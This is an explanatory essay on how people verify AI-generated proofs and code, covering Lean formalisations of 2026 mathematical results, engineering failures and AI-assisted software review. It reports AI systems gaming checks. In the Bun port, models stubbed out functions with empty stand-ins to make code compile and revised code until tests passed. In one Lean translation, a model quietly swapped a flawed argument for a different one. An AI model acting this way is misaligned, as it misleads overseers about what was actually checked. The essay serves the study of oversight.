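Their argument fits the experiments well, but it applies to someone judging a single answer. People judging a whole system can learn things from its workings that its answers would not reveal. Caruana and colleagues give an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records because hospitals treated asthmatics more intensively, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but doctors could recognize the mistake once they saw the rule.

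### Outputs that people can verify anyway

Opacity prevents people from inspecting a process, but this matters much less when they can verify the output another way, such as with a proof assistant or HMRC's payroll records. For example, explaining how the modular addition network works took Fourier analysis, but a patient person with a calculator could check its answers for all 12,769 input pairs.

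The outcome of a single case can't show whether a forecast about a person was right. Suppose a program gives a defendant a 70% chance of reoffending. If he reoffends, the forecast looks right, but if he doesn't, he may have been one of the other 30%. If the judge detains him, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended. Auditors can check whether about 700 of every 1,000 people with that score reoffended, but this verifies the program's average, not its forecast about him. He needs to know what the forecast was based on to contest it, so opacity does more damage here than in most cases.

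The limits that opacity places on oversight may be unnecessary. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was about as accurate as volunteers with no training in criminal justice. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did equally well.

Decisions that trade one value against another cannot be verified even on average. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the risk-scoring program COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose 60% of the people a program flags in each of two groups go on to reoffend, along with 20% of those it does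 not flag. If it flags 50 of 100 people in one group, it wrongly flags 20 of the 60 who do not reoffend. If it flags 20 of 100 in the other, it wrongly flags 8 of the 72 who do not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that, outside special cases, no risk-scoring program can give its scores the same meaning in two groups and also treat reoffenders equally across the groups, and non-reoffenders equally across the groups. Reading the program's code or testing its results would show which kind of fairness it provides, but not which kind a court should prefer. If a machine recommended one kind, people could check the recommendation only against their own reasons for preferring one to the other.

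## Verification in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that solved several famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians found some of these proofs very hard to check. This happened in the field where people ought to find it easiest to check an AI's work, since a proof contains its own evidence.

### How mathematicians accept a proof

Few mathematicians check a proof line by line. An author circulates a manuscript, colleagues read the parts they care about, and a journal asks one or more referees to examine it. The referees concentrate on the steps where such arguments usually fail. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through this process in 1993. One referee, Nick Katz, kept asking Wiles to explain a passage until it became clear that the proof had a gap. Wiles took about another year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor.

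After a theorem is published, other mathematicians use it in their own work, and if it is false, it will probably contradict something else they know sooner or later. They also find shorter proofs of correct theorems and teach them to students. This process is fairly reliable but slow. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, co-published a theorem in 1991 and believed it until 2013, although another mathematician had posted an argument against it in 1998.

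Someone who reads a proof properly learns that the theorem is true, that the written argument is right, and why the theorem holds. For most of history, reading the proof was the only way to learn any of this, so people had little reason to separate the three. A computer can now establish that a theorem is true while leaving people unsure whether the written argument is right or why the theorem holds.

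### Proofs too long to read

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, a calculation that nobody could repeat by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who called the four-color theorem proved had changed what "proof" meant. In his view, a proof had always been an argument that a person could survey from beginning to end, and trusting a computer's run was more like trusting an experiment. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who come to accept results because Simon, a genius among them, says he has checked them. Tymoczko thought that people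 had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but that those grounds came from experience and not from reading a proof.

In the same year, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing, simplifying and using it. They thought formal proofs about software would never go through this process because the proofs were too long and dull for anyone to read. They underestimated how much people would come to trust a small, well-tested checking program. But by discussing and reusing a theorem, people also learn whether it is worth knowing, which a checking program cannot determine.

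Referees could not fully check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof, announced in 1998, combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published it anyway. Hales wanted greater certainty, so he organised a project to formalise the whole proof. His team finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and corrected errors in the original.

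### What Lean checks

Lean is now the proof assistant that AI developers mostly use. A very simple theorem, that two even numbers add up to an even number, is enough to show how it works:

1. Somebody defines the terms. A whole number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k.
2. Somebody states the theorem. If a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof. If a is r + r and b is s + s, then a + b is (r + s) + (r + s), so r + s is the k that the definition asks for.
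4. Lean expands this into a complete chain of elementary steps, including those that people would find too obvious to write down.
5. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The reader has to trust the kernel. This is reasonable because the kernel is small, many people have examined it, and programmers have written independent versions that can repeat its checks.

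The reader also has to trust the axioms, the statements that Lean takes as given. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs three. One lets people treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets them pick a member of any non-empty collection, and the third lets them treat objects as the same once they have grouped them as equivalent. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026), a paper on sets of points with no two exactly one unit apart, is an example of careful reporting. It reuses 70 files of OpenAI's Lean code. The paper's own team compiled these files from source, had the kernel recheck everything the proof relies on, confirmed that only the three standard axioms appear, and named the one corollary they had not formalised.

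Lean lets people leave a gap in a proof by typing the word "sorry". The file still compiles, but with a warning, and the gap shows up in the list of axioms. A bad definition is harder to notice. Suppose step 1 had allowed k to be any number. Then every whole number would be even, including 3, which equals 1.5 + 1.5. Lean would still accept the theorem, even though the bad definition made it worthless.

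Lean's library can even give a value to a description that fits nothing. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because n + 0 = n. But the library returns 0 for the smallest member of an empty set, so Lean accepts the definition and can be used to prove statements about n.

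A proof using more complicated equations shows that no computer program can always tell whether a description of this kind fits anything, so no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. How often a good program would fail on the texts that mathematicians actually write remains largely open, and human translators presumably face the same limit.

Validation requires someone who knows the subject to read the definitions and the final statement and decide whether they match what mathematicians meant. For the theorem about even numbers, this takes a few seconds.

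### The unit distance problem

The Erdős conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026 concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. If neighbouring grid points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance exactly 1, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Finer grids can give each point more such neighbours, but the number grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The model proved that for some ε it does not stay below that bound. The proof kept the idea behind the grid but replaced the whole numbers with a series of increasingly complicated number systems.

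Nobody could have confirmed this by counting pairs. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper by nine mathematicians, gives a version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an ε that small, the formula guarantees two pairs per point only when n has more than 10³⁶ digits. The proof was therefore the only evidence, and people had to read it to check the result.

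Mathematicians were able to check the model's proof. Two mathematicians at OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the argument because he knew the number theory it used. The group of nine mathematicians then wrote a shorter proof. The model had used many prime numbers at once, and Will Sawin saw after reading its work that one was enough. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that by the end of May Sawin had also proved that some arrangements of n points have at least a constant times n^1.014114 pairs at distance one, a far larger exponent than the model's proof gave. That Sawin could simplify and strengthen the proof within weeks is strong evidence that he understood it.

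Even so, most mathematicians accept the result on the word of others. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that he lacks the background for a detailed assessment, although he would have recommended the paper to a top journal without hesitation. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people anything about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but it brings no new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had used ideas very close to published ones without crediting them. In her view, a person who knew of those results and did the same would be guilty of malpractice. Checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed the missing credits, because they don't affect whether a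 formal proof is valid.

The attempts to formalise the disproof varied in quality. In Park's example, an automated attempt filled its gaps with placeholders. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a much better one, in which an AI system wrote 14,831 lines of Lean with no placeholders. This formalisation assumes two earlier theorems from algebraic number theory instead of proving them. A separate formalisation by a system called Aleph Prover runs to about 33,000 lines and assumes the same two theorems.

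Assuming a known theorem is normal practice, but someone has to copy its statement correctly. If an error made the statement false, a person could use it to prove anything in Lean, including both the conjecture and its negation. *Beyond the Library* therefore checked both statements by hand against the original sources.

Other researchers soon built on Aleph Prover's code. *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (2026), a paper on the speed of algorithms, used that code and another AI system to formalise one of its lemmas. The paper states that the lemma rests on the same two theorems and a third. Reuse of this kind tests a proof less than it used to, because a mathematician once had to understand an argument to extend it, but a machine can build on another machine's Lean code without anyone reading it.

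### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow governed by them can "blow up", meaning that some tiny part of the fluid speeds up without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a flow can blow up. The company released a written proof and a formalisation in Lean.

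According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model formalised it in another 17 hours. The agents built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

Mathematicians believed the result but could learn little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown, who uses AI in his own work, said it was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting. This field had hard proofs before language models. Quanta Magazine reported in *Computer Proof 'Blows Up' Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) that mathematicians were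 struggling to verify a 177-page computer-assisted proof about a related set of equations. But people could question that proof's two human authors.

Many people assumed that the Lean code at least guaranteed the manuscript. Bastounis and his colleagues showed in October that it does not, and they began with an example from school algebra. Take

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true. They wrote a wrong proof of it, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are at least zero. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 when p(0) is 1. The first factor is also negative whenever x is below 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which cannot be negative because a square never is and x + 1 is at least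 zero. Lean accepted it. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted "the translation" would conclude that the wrong proof was right.

An AI system formalizing a written argument in Lean revises its proof until Lean's kernel accepts it, and the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the stated theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to find a different argument to succeed.

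Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the manuscript limits how sharply the solution of an equation can vary, given how smooth the input is. Smoothness is measured by derivatives, meaning rates of change, rates of change of those rates, and so on. According to the manuscript, m + 4 derivatives of the input are enough to control m derivatives of the solution. The closest result in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker.

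The estimates differ because the manuscript sums an infinite series whose terms shrink as the inverse cube of distance, whereas the Lean code uses a series whose terms shrink as the inverse fourth power. Both series have finite sums in this setting, so the manuscript's stronger estimate may well be right, but Lean has not checked it. The manuscript and the code also differ where the proof bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The two bounds there depend on different quantities and have different proofs.

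They told ChatGPT what they suspected about each passage, and it described the mismatch in under four minutes. They confirmed it by hand, which was slow. An AI system can therefore help people find where a text and its formalisation differ, at least after someone has identified the right page.

They make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, but they object that the Lean code gives no reason to believe it. Anders Hansen also thinks that the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. OpenAI had described the code as formalising the "results" in its papers, which is true even if the arguments differ. Still, it is a mistake for a reader, or an AI system that later learns from the manuscript, to trust each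 lemma in it because Lean has passed "the proof".

In the autumn of 2026 mathematicians had very good evidence that the theorem was true, no formal guarantee that the written argument was right, and little idea why the theorem held. Knowing only that a theorem is true can still be useful, for example to an engineer who needs to know whether a certain algorithm can exist and may not care why. Twenty-five Fields medallists argued in September that mathematicians have to care why. In their letter, which The Straits Times reported in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they called solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for insight. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes them as warning that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or cite earlier work. Their argument is close to Park's distinction between a proof and the capacity to understand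 it.

A failed translation can also affect the theorem itself. In the spring of 2026 Meta said that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues recount that experienced Lean users soon examined the code. Meta claimed in its paper to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Lean had accepted the code, and the other AI systems Meta used to check that the translations were faithful had missed errors that a few people who knew the subject could see by reading it.

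Those readers may not keep up. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to the same paper. Nobody has to read most of that, since the kernel can check the proofs. But people need to read every definition the final statement depends on, and those may be spread across many files.

### Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Another Millennium Prize Problem is to prove that the theory makes sense as mathematics (the "existence" part) and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that every particle it predicts has mass. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence part. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they examined it.

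The committee's members checked that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version of the proof matched the standard ones, and checked how well that version agreed with the written one, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They did not try to read the proof from start to finish. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

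Their later account shows why somebody had to read the statement of the theorem. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean could not have detected this problem, because the weaker theorem was true. Douglas and colleagues had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. They wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

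Experts still disagree about the answer. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's announcement was misleading. The official description of the prize problem excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit says OpenAI proved only the weak form. But Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the result a "very important milestone", and his co-author Arthur Jaffe sits on the committee. The dispute is about what the theorem amounts to, and nobody in it has challenged Lean's verification of the proof.

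The secrecy made the disagreement harder to resolve. Woit complained that people who knew the subject had no way to test OpenAI's claims while newspapers repeated them. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), he noted that a group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results had also called for immediate publication. The committee answered that its check had caught shortcomings, including a failure to properly credit earlier work, and that a short delay before release was sensible. But it accepted that a group should not set such a policy for itself. On 25 November it released everything it held.

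In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says that the committee's assessments mainly compare the Lean code with the written claims, and that the assessments of OpenAI's further claims about particle physics are very incomplete. He still denies that half of the prize problem has been solved.

### Who does the checking?

An expert can take days to refute a wrong proof that a model wrote in minutes. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set up a trial called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own unpublished research, with the answers encrypted, and invited people to try AI systems on them. OpenAI at first thought that six of its model's ten attempts were probably right, but accepted that one of the six was wrong after outside mathematicians had examined them. OpenAI employs good mathematicians, who had every reason to be careful about a public claim. Knowing one proof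 does not help a checker much when the model takes a different approach, because the checker still has to work through the new argument to find out whether it is correct.

The amount of AI-generated mathematics has since grown. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026), OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once in early October and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. If each paper needed two referees for two weeks each, the checking would take one person more than fifty years. Journals already ask many of the specialists who could do this work to referee papers written by humans.

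Supporters of formalisation expect it to reduce referees' work. If every submission came with a Lean proof, referees could stop looking for errors and instead ask whether the statement is the right one, whether it is new, and whether it matters. Some evidence supports this. Twelve referees spent four years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture without being able to certify it. The Yang–Mills committee was satisfied with a much longer proof less than a month after OpenAI finished formalising it, because the committee could concentrate on the statement.

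Formalisation can also help people understand a proof. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a theorem of his because he was not completely sure of its proof. They confirmed the difficult part within about six months, and Scholze said that answering their questions had taught him what made the argument work. The people writing the Lean code had to understand each step, so they asked him questions that nobody would need to ask if a machine wrote the code.

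Lean also saves referees less work if they have to check that the written paper matches the code. Authors could avoid this by having the Lean proof translated back into prose, but as Bastounis and colleagues point out, somebody would then have to check the translation. For now, a journal can accept a theorem because Lean has verified the proof and experts have read the statement, but it may still have to referee the paper in the ordinary way. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

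The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) makes human authors alone responsible for the correctness of published work and the accuracy of its citations, whatever tools they used. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks authors to disclose their tools and to supply formal proofs where feasible. Professional organisations might also require a human description of the central arguments in a machine's proof. The declaration accepts press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review but not a replacement.

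These rules are voluntary and depend on people wanting to publish. A university mathematician who puts her name to a false theorem damages her reputation, so she has good reason to check a model's output. A company that posts a manuscript on its own website doesn't need a journal and might not name an author. Woit observed that no physicist's name appears on the 1,147 pages about Yang–Mills. The committee that released them marked each item as unassessed and said publication was not an endorsement.

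## Verification in engineering

The drawings for a new bridge carry the name of someone who is responsible for them, which OpenAI's 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory do not. A bridge needs such a person because nobody can prove that it will stand. An engineer may calculate the forces on every beam correctly and still be wrong about the concrete, the builders or the weight of future lorries.

Engineers combine checks that fail in different ways. A colleague recalculates the main forces, preferably by another method. The designer adds a safety margin, which also protects against mistakes nobody has thought of. Manufacturers test parts until they break. In 2006 Airbus bent an A380's wing until it snapped, at about 1.45 times the greatest load it was expected to meet in service. The rules required 1.5, so Airbus strengthened the wing. Owners bring risky structures into use in stages, for example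 by filling a new reservoir a few metres at a time while they watch the dam for leaks.

### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a design must have been in "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers takes this to mean that the engineer was involved from conception to completion, and holds that reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

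Professional bodies have applied the same idea to AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers said in a 2024 policy statement that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board reviewed the case of an engineer who used AI-assisted drafting software for a set of plans and gave them only a cursory look. The client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of the software.

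This definition requires much more than most laws on human oversight do. If an AI system produces a full set of drawings in ten minutes, the engineer can take part only by writing the instructions and reading the result. To be in charge in the older sense, she would have to choose the layout, set the loads and work out the main forces herself, which would use up much of the time she had saved. The definition does not specify how much of this work is enough.

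An engineer in responsible charge can refuse to seal a design, and the project usually can't go ahead without a seal. This puts the engineer in a better position than the safety driver in Elish's account of the Uber crash. But most American states don't require engineers who work for manufacturers to have a licence, and hardly any programmers have one.

### Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, into a fjord so that the deck could be floated into place on top. When the base was about five metres short of the planned depth, a wall cracked and seawater came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and imploded. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million.

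The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Small triangular shafts, called tricells, ran between them and were open at the top, so they filled with seawater, which pushed outwards on their walls. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from an association for engineers who use computer simulation, shows how to find the force on such a wall by hand. With the five-metre wall in its simplified model, the calculation goes like this:

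1. At a depth of 65 metres, water presses on each square metre with a force of about 65 tonnes.
2. A strip of wall five metres long and one metre high therefore carries about 325 tonnes.
3. The strip is symmetrical, so each end has to hold half of that, or about 163 tonnes.

This last figure is the shear, the force that acts to slide the wall past its support. The designers' computer model underestimated it by about 45%, so it would have given about 90 tonnes for this strip.

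The model was far more detailed than the hand calculation. It divided the base into 23,000 pieces, or finite elements, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*. A finite element program calculates how each piece deforms and estimates the stresses from that. The estimates need not balance the load exactly, and with large pieces they can be badly wrong. When NAFEMS repeated the analysis with large pieces, some of the calculated forces pointed the wrong way. With the smallest pieces it tried, the answer still varied by about a fifth depending on where the engineer read it.

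The cruder method did better because it calculated much less. The ends of the wall must together support the whole load, whatever the concrete is like inside, so simple arithmetic gives the shear exactly. That arithmetic cannot show how stress varies from point to point, which is why a computer model was used.

The designers checked some places by hand, but chose them from a list of critical locations that the software had produced. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, explain that the ends of the tricell walls were not on the list because the software had underestimated the force there and overestimated the wall's strength. People who check an AI system's work only where the system reports low confidence would likewise miss errors where it reports high confidence.

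The hand calculation might not have saved the platform by itself. The wall would have to withstand 70 metres of water, and the designers needed it to hold to one and a half times that depth, or 105 metres. The Norwegian concrete code predicted that it would hold to 120 metres, so an engineer who calculated the shear correctly but relied on the code for the wall's strength could still have approved it. The designers also could not make the wall much thicker as a precaution, because the base had to float.

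After the accident, the design firm hired Collins and Vecchio, who predicted failure at 62 metres. The actual figure was an estimated 65. They also used a computer program, but theirs modelled cracked concrete based on years of laboratory tests. They already knew which wall had failed, so their prediction is weaker evidence than one made before the accident.

The designers worked out the replacement by hand, using the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier, because correcting the software would have taken a long time and the idle gas field was losing perhaps $1 million a day. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure and most of it was standing. Collins and colleagues add that "expensive and very formal quality assurance procedures" had missed the original errors.

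### Aircraft software

Margins are hard to build into software. A wall can be 10% stronger than it needs to be, but one wrong character can make a program fail completely. Aviation relies instead on controlling how people write and check the code. The main standard, DO-178C, sets the amount of checking by the worst thing a fault could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives to meet | Of these, with an independent checker | What tests must exercise |
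|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and to trace the code back to requirements. Code with no requirement behind it may do something nobody asked for, so developers must explain it or remove it.

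At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. For example, a program might open the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Testers need at least three cases: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails. The tests show that each condition matters if the reversers open in the first case and stay shut in the other two.

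Certification under DO-178C does not produce a failure rate, because under the 3/p rule, establishing one for catastrophic faults would take an impractical amount of failure-free testing. Regulators instead infer that software is safe from how carefully it was developed, and the good record of airliners supports the inference. But DO-178C takes the requirements given to the software as its starting point, so it checks whether the code meets them more than whether they are the right ones. Code can therefore fully meet a dangerous requirement, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

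Neural networks fit this scheme badly. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain" to particular numbers among the millions set by training. Checkers also learn almost nothing from measuring how much code the tests exercise, because the program that multiplies those numbers is short and processing a single photograph may run nearly all of it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a substitute called "learning assurance", which it described in a 2024 concept paper and began turning into formal specifications in November 2025. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and tests the finished model on data kept apart from training. The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that keep learning in service. Under this approach,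 people check the data instead of the code, and they still have to judge whether the data resemble the weather and runways the aircraft will encounter and the cameras it will use.

### More code than people can read

Most software goes through much lighter checks. A programmer proposes a change (a pull request), a colleague reads it, automatic tests run, and the team merges it into the product. AI has strained this process.

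In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. The share that the team merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes also fell slightly.

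These steady rates are good evidence that the code didn't suddenly become much worse, because engineers would have reverted a lot of it if it had kept breaking the product. But a low revert rate, like a low override rate, may only mean that nobody has noticed the faults. A security hole that no attacker has found doesn't cause a revert, and neither does working code that nobody will be able to modify in two years. Engineers also often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.

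The merge rate is even less informative, because the people deciding what to merge were checking differently. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the company was producing about three times as many pull requests, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. People were still commenting on more pull requests than before, but they were approving far more without comment.

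*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it.

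Much of the extra code never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that the latest tools brought the total rise in coding activity to 180%. Yet these developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, MIT Sloan reports. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not increase.

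Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link. Releasing software takes both AI effort and human effort, and one is a poor replacement for the other. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity, where A is AI effort, H is human effort, both start at 1 and both have equal weight (a choice made here only for illustration), output is

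(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) rises to 2.8 and human effort (H) stays at 1, output increases by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by no more than 26%. Human effort here includes deciding what to build as well as checking it, so the finding does not show that review alone is limiting releases. The flat use of apps suggests that some of the new software attracted few users.

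### The Bun port

In May 2026 one engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised the translation of Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to about 64 copies of a Claude model at a time translated its 535,496 lines in 11 days. The work would once have taken a team about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

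Nobody read all of the new code. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million comparisons on each major operating system. The suite is written in a third language, so it could test both the old and new versions. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors that Zig's would accept, although about 4% of the new code is in blocks where some of that protection is off. At least two other copies of Claude checked each piece of work for faults. They were given only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner read much of the code himself and made sure the tests were actually running.

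Sumner also watched how the copies of Claude worked. When he asked for code that would compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions instead of repairing each function by hand.

The new version passed every test on every platform, yet it had at least 19 faults that the old one did not. One came from a kind of check that looks almost the same in both languages. Rust leaves this check out of the version that users receive, which also removed a necessary step inside it. The fault was easy to miss because the developers' own version still worked. The AI systems had kept revising the code until the tests passed, so the passes were weaker evidence than they would have been for code written without seeing the results. Sumner merged the code before he was ready to make it a numbered release, which gave early users time to find some of the faults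 the tests had missed.

Translation is unusually easy to check this way because the old program's behavior shows what the new one should do in almost every case. Sumner could also rely on tests that people had built up over years. A team that asks AI for a new program and its tests at the same time has no such independent standard.

### What a verified kernel proves

A few programs have been proved to meet their specifications, not only tested. The best-known is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) describes a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires. Testing and use had already revealed 16 defects, and the proof revealed another 144. Later proofs showed that the specification itself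 implies useful security properties, such as that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but other assumptions remain. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in common processors that lets one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. The proof did not cover these timing differences. It also cannot protect a file if whoever sets up the system gives the wrong program permission to read it.

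All this took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line of code, which is why so few programs have such proofs. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that language models would sharply reduce this work. The Lean proofs that OpenAI's models wrote in 2026 suggest he was right about the work of writing proofs, at least in mathematics.

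Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Claude rewrote a widely used compression library in Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is an ideal specification because it is one sentence long and everyone agrees with it. Another programmer later tested the library with many odd inputs and found faults in an unverified part and in the software that runs Lean programs.

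Making proofs easier to produce would help Bun less, because it has no formal specification, only its tests and the behavior its users are used to. Writing a specification could be harder than translating the program was.

### Safety cases

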